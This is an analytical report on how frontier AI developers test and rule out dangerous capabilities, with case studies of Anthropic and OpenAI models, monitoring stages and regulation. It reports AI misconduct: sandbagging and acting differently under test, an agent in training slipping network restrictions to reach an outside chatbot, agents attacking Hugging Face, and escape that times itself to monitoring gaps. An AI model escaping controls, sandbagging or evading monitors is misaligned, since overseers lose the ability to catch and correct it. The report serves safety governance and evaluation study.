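Reviewers also start from the developer's choice of threats and evidence, so they may share its blind spots. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers overstate the reliability of their tests of model behaviour, and that METR made similar but more cautious claims in its own first risk report. Redwood considers tests of whether a model can act covertly especially weak, partly because of evaluation awareness and possible sandbagging. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. An independent risk case would address more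 of this problem than a review does, if the people writing it could run their own tests.

### Judging a published rule-out

A reader can learn a good deal about a rule-out from what the developer has disclosed, starting with whether the tests match the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns that companies often test narrow tasks and then make claims about broad abilities. For example, a model's failure at 20 programming exercises is little evidence of whether it could help someone grow a virus.

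Sample size matters too. A model that solves 8 of 20 tasks scores 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. If it solves 160 of 400, the score is still 40%, but the interval is only about 35% to 45%. With a cutoff of 50%, only the larger test can support a rule-out.

The growth forecast and the date of the next test matter most when a model is already close to the threshold.

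| What to check | A good report gives | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and sample sizes | Each score, the number of tasks, and the tries per task | The developer says only that the model did better or worse than an earlier one |
| Level of concern | The score that would have changed the decision, fixed before the test | The developer gives no such score, or chose it after seeing the results |
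| Elicitation effort | The tools, fine-tuning and time used, and whether scores were still rising | The model had one attempt, or refused many of the questions |
| Human baseline | How experts and realistic attackers did on the same tasks | The only comparison is with other models |
| Expected growth | How far scores might rise before the next test, and why | The finding covers only the model and tools on the day of the test |
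| Next test | A date, or a measurable change that will trigger it | The developer promises to test again "as needed" |
| Independent access | Who checked the work, what they could see, who paid them, and what they were free to publish | The developer names outside experts but doesn't describe their role |

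## Models for which the claim held, failed or could not be settled

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, in October 2025. It concluded that the model was well below the thresholds for ASL-3 protection and released it under ASL-2, although it had released its two previous models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

The main threshold was significant help with known biological weapons for people with basic technical training. Because Haiku 4.5 was not among the most capable models, Anthropic relied on automated tests. It held no expert sessions or uplift trials and didn't ask its government partners to test the model before release. It tested several versions, including some without refusal training, and reported results for the version that scored highest on most tests.

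The case rested mainly on a comparison with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 in May 2025.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Biological sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
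| Hard software problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved in 30 tries | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

The two long virology tasks gave opposite results. Each has one part on designing genetic sequences and one on laboratory protocols, and the overall score is roughly the product of the two. Haiku 4.5 did well on protocols both times (0.88 and 0.87), but its sequence score fell from 0.87 on the first task to 0.19 on the second. Anthropic reasonably took this as a sign that the model was not reliably good at sequence design. However, an attacker whose project resembled the first task would have got more help from Haiku 4.5 than from Sonnet 4.

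Another test measured whether a model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. Haiku 4.5 fully met three of the test's five criteria. On the one criterion that models were still far from meeting reliably, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 and Sonnet 4.5, a model with ASL-3 protection, scored 0.42.

Anthropic judged that the results together were enough for a rule-out. They show that Haiku 4.5 was about as capable as Sonnet 4, so the argument is as good as the one for Sonnet 4. Stein-Perlman had objected that Anthropic based the Sonnet 4 rule-out largely on that model being weaker than Opus 4. The virology score of 32% also can't show that Haiku 4.5 lacks an expert's knowledge, because experts average about 22% on SecureBio's version of the test.

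The software test had a cutoff of 50% but only 45 problems, so the 95% interval around the 36.6% score is wide, from about 24% to 51%, and just includes the cutoff. This result mattered less because the cutoff was a warning threshold, and passing it would not by itself have required ASL-3.

The claim held in the sense that Anthropic left the ASL-2 safeguards in place. It did not hold for the next model of the same class, Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026 with safeguards for models that can significantly help novices with known weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Haiku 5.5 had scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, which already had those safeguards, on four automated tests. Anthropic could therefore rule out the ability to give novices such help for about a year longer in its smallest models than in its largest.

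### Claude Opus 4 and safeguards as a precaution

As it had expected, Anthropic could no longer make the same argument for its largest models in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2, but had improved on some of the proxy tasks. After that launch, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next leading model whether or not it had shown they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required, and expected to need practice in running them.

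Anthropic tested Opus 4 with trials of how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and several question sets. The model was clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, including those about acquiring viruses. Some outside specialists reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, so it applied that standard. Sonnet 4, which had improved less, stayed under ASL-2.

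The claim that Opus 4 was far below the threshold failed, but Anthropic did not find that the model had crossed it. Anthropic was still studying that question when it released the model, and said it might return to ASL-2 if the baseline protections turned out to be enough.

The new deployment safeguards were mainly classifiers, separate AI models that read Opus 4's prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report ways around the classifiers, and exempted some vetted customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would have blocked. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions.

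Anthropic had not settled the question 16 months later. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the known-weapons threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed the threshold because the model was more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" the same way. Three weeks later, it used nearly the same reasoning for Opus 5.5.

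A precaution adopted for one model has become the starting assumption for its successors, without any measurement to confirm it. This is safe in practice because it leads to more protection. But it means the growing number of models with these safeguards is not evidence that AI now helps novices make weapons.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 at reasonable cost. The classifiers added a moderate amount of computation, and the company had expected their mistakes to affect only a narrow range of traffic. A developer can more easily take precautions under uncertainty when the next level of protection is fairly inexpensive. This is much harder when the next level would require security against the most capable state attackers, which a study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Anthropic, called "currently not possible".

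### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), an announcement of the rewritten policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but nobody can establish whether it has passed it. Anthropic's models have enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, because a novice may be unable to use the models' knowledge.

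An example with invented numbers shows how a test loses its value as models improve. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance a model could give novices significant help. Models that can do so pass the quick tests 99% of the time. A few years ago, harmless models passed only 5% of the time, so a pass would have raised the estimate from 20% to 83%. Today harmless models pass 90% of the time, so a pass raises it only to 22%. A fail would still lower the estimate to about 2%, but hardly any leading model fails.

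Slower studies have not settled the question. Anthropic supported the biology uplift trial by Hong and colleagues, but its results were also ambiguous and soon out of date.

Anthropic says the ambiguity undermined one of the main purposes of its policy, which was to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing them evidence that a model had reached an important threshold. Doubt is enough to justify a company protecting its own models, but it is a weak argument for asking competitors to adopt the same protections or a legislature to require them. Anthropic gave this as one of three reasons for restructuring the policy, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and higher-level requirements that a single company might be unable to meet.

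The explanation is credible, because the company had already adopted safeguards that it could not prove were necessary. But ambiguity is also convenient for a developer, because nobody can show that it has broken a promise tied to a threshold without showing that its model has passed it. A developer can limit this problem by acting as though the model had passed the threshold, as Anthropic did in biology. The commentator thezvi argues more generally that if a model does extremely well on every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has the ability or accept that it needed better tests.

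### Automated research from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic did not presume that about automated research. At the time, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had chosen cutoff scores on short, well-defined tasks, and if a model scored below them, it could rule out the ability without further argument.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, roughly reached those scores. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, based on general impressions of it and a survey of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the company's programming tool. None of them thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. The company expected Opus 4.5 to lose direction over several weeks of work and to collaborate poorly with colleagues. But Anthropic thought a model with very effective scaffolding might not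 be far from the threshold.

Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and exceeded most of the short-task thresholds. In a new survey, none of 16 employees believed that it could fully automate the job, even with tools likely to appear soon. But Anthropic also reported that some of them thought it already could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. The company again concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on the survey and impressions.

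| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-task tests | Just reached the scores for an easy rule-out | Exceeded most of them |
| Staff who thought it could replace a junior researcher | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Effect of better scaffolding | Might bring a model near the threshold | More than doubled one test score, and some staff thought it could be enough |
| Finding | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
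| Additional step | Promise of sabotage risk reports for stronger models | Sabotage risk report |

The finding stayed the same, but the evidence for it became weaker. The survey was unanimous, but it asked only about complete replacement. A model that did 90% of a junior researcher's work would get the same "no" as one that did 10%, so the result is weak evidence of how far the model was below the threshold. SmarterX, an AI company's blog, reports that the 16 employees surveyed estimated their productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. They also thought the model could work alone for days but could not manage itself through a week-long task. The estimates may be too high, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The employees also worked for the company whose product they were judging.

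Whether Opus 4.6 passed one test's cutoff may have depended on its scaffolding. SmarterX reports that the model reached 427x on a task about optimising low-level code, where Anthropic considered 300x equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic describes an exceptional score on one automated test, where experimental scaffolding more than doubled the result from its standard software. If these are the same result, the model scored less than 214x with the standard software, which is below the cutoff.

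Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for the model's own tests and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could have used that access to influence its own assessment. Anthropic found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 and didn't consider the risk significant, but warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

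Anthropic responded to the growing doubt by making its compliance depend less on the rule-out. A model that crossed the threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which both Opus models already had, and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report to the same standard for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It would then comply with its policy whether or not a model had crossed the threshold. In the first such report, on Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

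This is a sensible way to deal with a measurement that no longer works, and it uses the same logic as the ASL-3 precaution for Opus 4. But instead of ruling out a capability, the developer has to establish in a sabotage report what the model would try to do and whether anyone would catch it.

thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5. Anthropic itself had called its assessments more subjective than it would like. It soon replaced the threshold, so nobody ever established when, or whether, a model crossed the old one.

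### Astra's 25 days

OpenAI was much faster to settle a harder question, whether Astra had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had them, 25 days after first saying that it could not rule them out.

The change in August triggered new safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for dangerous actions. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted while the finding was still in doubt.

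The precaution disrupted OpenAI's work more than ASL-3 had disrupted Anthropic's. OpenAI had already paused some training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for secure environments, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation it covered. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

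Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered stronger evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

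Specialists then gave Astra well-defended targets. It built a complete browser attack that let a web page run commands on the user's computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are much more direct than the biological evidence. Testers can safely let a model attack a copy of real software, and a working attack proves that the model can produce one, but they can't run an equivalent test with a pathogen. This probably explains why OpenAI needed less than a month to reach a finding about Astra, while Anthropic still can't say whether Opus 4's successors have crossed a lower threshold.

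The designation still required judgment. A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI did not say how many systems count as many. Its published examples involve a browser, an operating system and one browser component. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a briefing in which OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said that Astra could find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems. It was reasonable not to wait for more examples, since a wrong designation would mainly lead to unnecessary safeguards.

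Astra's release then depended on whether its safeguards were adequate. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring, limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. It concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

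### Rule-outs of the next threshold up

In biology, Anthropic's remaining rule-outs concern novel weapons. Such rule-outs were already difficult when the threshold concerned state weapons programmes. In a trial with Opus 4.5, experts produced substantially better plans than with earlier models, but the plans still contained errors that would have made them fail. With Opus 4.6, the experts did slightly worse, although the model had scored higher on biology tests. Anthropic considered both models below the threshold but found the rule-outs "less clear" than it would like. Its doubt came largely from the threat model, because governments keep much of what they know about such programmes secret.

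The judgment remained difficult in 2026, after Anthropic rewrote the threshold to focus on whether a model could replace scarce specialists. In June, the company placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this finding much less clear than for previous models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers who used it without safeguards. In July, Anthropic also placed Opus 5 below the threshold. In September, it reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and then for Opus 5.5.

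The finding for Opus 5.5 relies on specific weaknesses that experts found while working with it. According to Anthropic, the model struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on summaries of papers, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject didn't notice. The last weakness is especially relevant because a team that needs a specialist to catch the model's errors can't use the model to replace that specialist. But someone from a neighbouring field might catch enough of them, and better literature search software could correct the reliance on summaries.

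Anthropic went beyond the safeguards for known weapons by restricting access to some of Opus 5.5's abilities in biology research, as it had for Fable 5.1 (the version of Mythos 5.1 for general release). A model that the company judges to be below a threshold can therefore still get more protection than the next lower threshold requires. This reduces the harm if the company's judgment is wrong, but it also limits legitimate biologists' access to the model.

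For automated research, the company gave a number:

- Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test based on real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved.
- Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

This is better than an unexplained conclusion, because readers can see the gap and check how it changes with the next model. But one score doesn't show how fast the gap is closing, and the 85% is an estimate about a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic also had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and METR's tests gave consistent results.

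Anthropic extended these findings to two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, because it considered them less capable. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on an index that combines many tests, just below Opus 5.5's 169.12. Anthropic released both smaller models without the extra biology restrictions because it judged them to be well below Opus 5.5 in the skills needed for novel weapons.

Relying on an overall capability index saves weeks of expert work, but a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at one task. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test of predicting RNA sequence properties. Anthropic noticed this and checked whether the model could use its predictions to design new sequences, which it struggled to do. If the company had relied only on the index, it would have missed the strong prediction result.

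### How much warning the checks gave

The table compares the main cases. Known weapons, novel weapons and automated research refer to the thresholds in force at the time.

| Model and date | Threshold | Main evidence | Decision | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Known weapons | Clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks | Could not rule it out | ASL-3 as a precaution |
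| Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Known weapons | Similar to Sonnet 4 on automated tests | Ruled out | ASL-2 |
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Automated research | Just reached the short-task scores, 0 of 18 staff | Ruled out | ASL-3, with a promise of sabotage reports |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automated research | Exceeded most short-task scores, 0 of 16 staff | Ruled out, with more doubt | ASL-3 and a sabotage report |
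| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical cybersecurity | Strong early test results and expert assessments | Could not rule it out | Some work paused, tighter controls |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical cybersecurity | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Reached | More refusals and monitoring, limited access |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Novel weapons | Weak at new ideas, errors that non-experts missed | Ruled out | ASL-3 and extra biology restrictions |
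| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Automated research | 55.8%, against 85% for a replacement | Ruled out | No new safeguard tied to this finding |

The most useful warning came before Opus 4, from the improvement in 3.7 Sonnet. The improvement was too small to change that model's safeguards, but it led Anthropic to start preparing for the next model, and ASL-3 safeguards were ready when Opus 4 launched. If Anthropic had waited until it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold, it would have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and releasing it with too little protection.

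OpenAI had much less time with Astra. Its policy requires safeguards against a Critical model during development, so the warning should come before such a model exists. By 7 August, Astra was already in use inside the company, and nobody outside can tell how long it had been capable of these attacks. OpenAI needed three more weeks of work before it restarted its largest training run, although part of that work was a response to the Hugging Face attack.

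OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026, about seven months before it designated Astra. That was an earlier signal, but reaching one threshold doesn't show when a model will reach the next. GPT-5.6 Sol was still at High, and the next model reached Critical.

For automated research, the short-task tests gave early enough warning that an easy rule-out would soon be impossible. They showed this with Opus 4.5, and an easy rule-out was no longer possible with Opus 4.6. However, the tests could not show how many models away the threshold itself was. According to thezvi, Google could not rule out several thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon, so it may face the same difficulty.

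### Why a correct rule-out is hard to confirm

A mistaken rule-out can come to light when someone gets a model to do what its developer said it couldn't, but no such event confirms a correct one. If Haiku 4.5 really can't help novices make a weapon, nobody will make one with its help, but very probably nobody would in any given year even if it could.

When catastrophes are rare, a year without one is weak evidence that a rule-out was right. As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a rule-out is wrong. If the model is dangerous, there is a 1% chance that investigators trace an attack to it within a year. If it is harmless, there is a 0.1% chance that they wrongly blame it for one. After a year in which they attribute no attack to it, the chance that the rule-out was wrong has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%.

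Precautions make it even harder to judge from the record whether a model was dangerous. If nobody uses Opus 4 to make a weapon, the model may have been too weak to help, the classifiers may have stopped those who tried, or nobody may have tried, and Anthropic can't find out which by waiting.

A developer can learn more by testing old models again. The weights of Haiku 4.5 don't change, so Anthropic could repeat the tests behind the model's rule-out a year later, using the best tools and training methods available by then. If the scores hardly changed, the original margin was probably large enough to cover what attackers could add in that year. If the scores rose past the level of concern, Anthropic would learn how much its testers had underestimated the model and could allow for a similar error in its current rule-outs.

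## How capability checks fit with other risk monitoring

Retesting an old model can show that its testers underestimated it. But capability tests don't show what people are using a model for, how it behaves in ordinary work, whether someone has stolen its weights, or whether its safeguards still work. Developers need other monitoring to learn these things, and the results can overturn an earlier conclusion that a model is far below a danger threshold.

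### What each kind of monitoring is for

Developers look for actual misuse by monitoring how people use their models. Classifiers flag suspicious requests as they arrive, and investigators look for patterns afterwards. OpenAI uses both AI agents and human reviewers to find users who may be planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's investigators can also connect evidence from several accounts, which helps them detect an attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking requests. Threat intelligence adds information about the attackers, such as which groups are using AI and what methods they share.

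For some harms, monitoring is more useful than capability testing. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better way to deal with influence operations than testing models beforehand. Many models can write a persuasive post, and the harm comes from someone publishing thousands of such posts under false names.

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). A model may refuse a request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times. It may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI replays records of its staff's programming work, using a new model, and observes what the model does.

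Security audits look for ways to steal a model's weights. But someone can copy a model's abilities without the weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that even harmless programming answers may teach the second model skills useful in cyberattacks. The second model would then have those skills without the original's safeguards. An audit that covered only the weights would miss this kind of copying, so OpenAI also investigates coordinated attempts to extract its models' capabilities.

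| Problem | Main monitoring | Finding that should prompt a new capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Usage monitoring and threat intelligence | A user gets the model to do something it failed to do in tests |
| Harmful behaviour in real use | Alignment tests, monitoring of real work, incident reports | The model does something unprompted that testers thought it couldn't do |
| Theft or copying | Security audits, investigations of suspicious accounts | Someone may be able to retrain the model in ways the testers didn't try |
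| Failing safeguards | Red-teaming, rewards for reporting weaknesses, incident reports | The rule-out assumed that attackers had only limited access |

### From an incident to a new test

Someone has to recognise when an incident contradicts an earlier finding, but incident investigators may never have read the case for leaving the safeguards unchanged. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If investigators have a list of those conditions, they know which incidents to pass on to the testers.

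For example, in the invented case of the twenty practice networks, the developer left its safeguards unchanged because its weakest model broke into only four networks and lost track of its plan after about a dozen steps. Suppose the developer also recorded that the finding depends on this weakness.

Two months after release, usage monitoring flags a customer who used the model to break into a real company's network. Investigators close the account, warn the company and save the transcripts. The attack took 60 steps. The customer had written a short program that restarted the model every ten steps with a fresh copy of the plan.

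The testers build the same program and run the model on all twenty networks again. This time the model breaks into 13. It still hasn't done the most dangerous task, but the developer can no longer rely on the weakness that justified the rule-out, so it strengthens its safeguards by adding classifiers that block network attacks and restricting some tools to vetted security professionals. Red-teamers then try to get the customer's program past the new classifiers. The testers also add the program to their standard methods and retest the developer's other models, including unreleased ones.

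If the model had broken into only four networks again, the customer's own skill would have been a more likely explanation for the attack. The rule-out could have stood, but the developer would still have had to fix the gap that let the attack through. In either case, the developer should contain the incident before starting the retest, which could take weeks.

An incident at OpenAI followed part of this sequence. On 20 September 2026, an agent being trained used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

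The incident was evidence of ability as well as a security failure, because the agent had found a way around its restrictions. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment. If a model gets out, the company learns of both a security weakness and an ability to consider in its next assessment.

### Models that nobody plans to release

OpenAI's July 2026 Hugging Face incident shows why capability checks have to cover training and internal use. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a rule requiring assessment only before public release would not have applied to it.

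Models can also be riskier during research than after release. They may not have finished safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Researchers sometimes use them on a scale few customers could afford. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A test of one agent could badly underestimate what such a group can do.

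In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but it acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

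### OpenAI's reviews from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
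|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and experiments in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigations |

During research, OpenAI keeps frontier training off the internet because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It monitors everything these models write, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In September, though, most of the delay came after a person had started checking the alert, and a faster shutdown won't help much if staff take two hours to decide whether to order it.

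Internal deployment is a large step because the model may gain access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, for instance, is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Before external release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use, which are especially valuable because they come from real work.

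OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model escapes its isolated environment in 1% of attempts and monitoring misses 10% of escapes. If the failures are independent, the model escapes unnoticed in 0.1% of attempts. But if it can detect when the monitoring isn't working and tries to escape only then, the figure could be as high as 1%. Testing a model's stealth therefore helps a developer judge how much protection the layers give together.

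OpenAI itself also makes the decisions at each stage. In November, the company agreed to give four outside organisations deeper access to its models and systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

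Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its models that are public on a particular date, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing their own goals. Any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts as one of these internal models.

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic must explain how it chose its threat models, then give the evidence about each AI model's abilities and behaviour. It describes the protections and how well they work. For each threat, it estimates the remaining risk and says whether it believes a model has crossed the relevant threshold. Finally, it gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

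If Anthropic found that a model could help a novice make a weapon, the remaining risk would depend on how often its classifiers stopped such requests, how quickly it caught people who got past them, and how hard the weights were to steal. A weakness in any of these could change a risk report's conclusion even if the capability score stayed the same.

Anthropic also has to report noteworthy changes to its protections since the previous report, including temporary changes. This makes it harder to describe strong safeguards in one report and quietly relax them afterwards. If Anthropic thinks one of its models poses a significant risk, it must acknowledge this even when other companies' models are just as dangerous.

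OpenAI reviews a model when it is about to gain more access, which is when a mistake matters most, but reviewing models one at a time could miss risks that several models create together. Anthropic's reports can cover these combined risks, but months may pass between reports. Anthropic partly fills this gap by publishing analyses of individual models in the meantime.

### When a model has passed the threshold

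Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report, which explains how the company will limit the danger and how it has checked that the safeguards work. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews both before advising on release.

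Capability testing then turns to the next threshold, which for Anthropic's models was whether they could help create novel weapons. Testers also need to know whether the model can defeat its own safeguards. In its recommendations on sabotage, Anthropic expects early safety arguments to depend heavily on what models can't do. As that becomes harder to show, developers will need more evidence about monitoring, limits on access, and whether their models are inclined to deceive people.

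Apollo Research is examining an argument of this kind at OpenAI. According to thezvi, it will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. None of these is a claim that the models are incapable of such behaviour.

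How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on the threat. In one test, attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models had produced in response to earlier prompts. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, someone who wanted 100,000 examples to train a copy would need about 50 million attempts. But against a safeguard with the same failure rate, someone who needed only one dangerous answer would have about a 63% chance of getting it within 500 attempts.

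Developers also need to retest safeguards more often than abilities, because a published method for evading a model's classifiers could spread in a day, while attackers may take months to find a way of getting much better performance from the model.

### Thresholds or an overall judgment

The strongest reason to assess overall risk is that the danger a model poses depends only partly on its capability. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse each of two models in a year. Model A's safeguards stop half of them, and each person who gets through raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Model B is more capable, so each person who gets through raises the chance by 1 in 10,000, but its safeguards stop 99% of them. With these invented figures, A adds about 0.5% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and B adds about 0.1%, even though a rule based only on capability would rank B as more dangerous.

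Thresholds can also give developers a reason not to declare that a model has crossed them. GovAI notes that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have required very costly protections or even a pause. Developers have less to lose by being candid when a finding has no automatic consequence.

But without an automatic consequence, nothing forces a developer to act. Researchers at GovAI were concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They thought there wouldn't be the same reaction if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and still justified releasing the model. They were less worried than some others, partly because the old commitment had an escape clause and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. After a closer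 look, they came to view the new policy more favorably overall, particularly because the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent.

An overall judgment is also easier to adjust. If B's safeguards stopped only 90% of attempts, B would add 1% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, twice as much as A. A developer that wanted to release B could justify doing so by being slightly optimistic about B's classifiers. It is harder to argue away a threshold that the developer set in advance.

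A developer can combine capability thresholds with an overall risk assessment. Reaching a threshold could automatically require a full assessment, stronger interim protections and notice to outsiders, and the overall assessment would then determine what happens next. Anthropic's policy keeps some of this structure, since the company still reports whether its models have crossed its thresholds. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a model past its automated-research threshold, holds a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

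### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that follow the Code of Practice send their model reports to the EU's AI Office.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. These summaries matter for research models like the one in the Hugging Face incident, which may never have a public release that would prompt a report.

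New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened.

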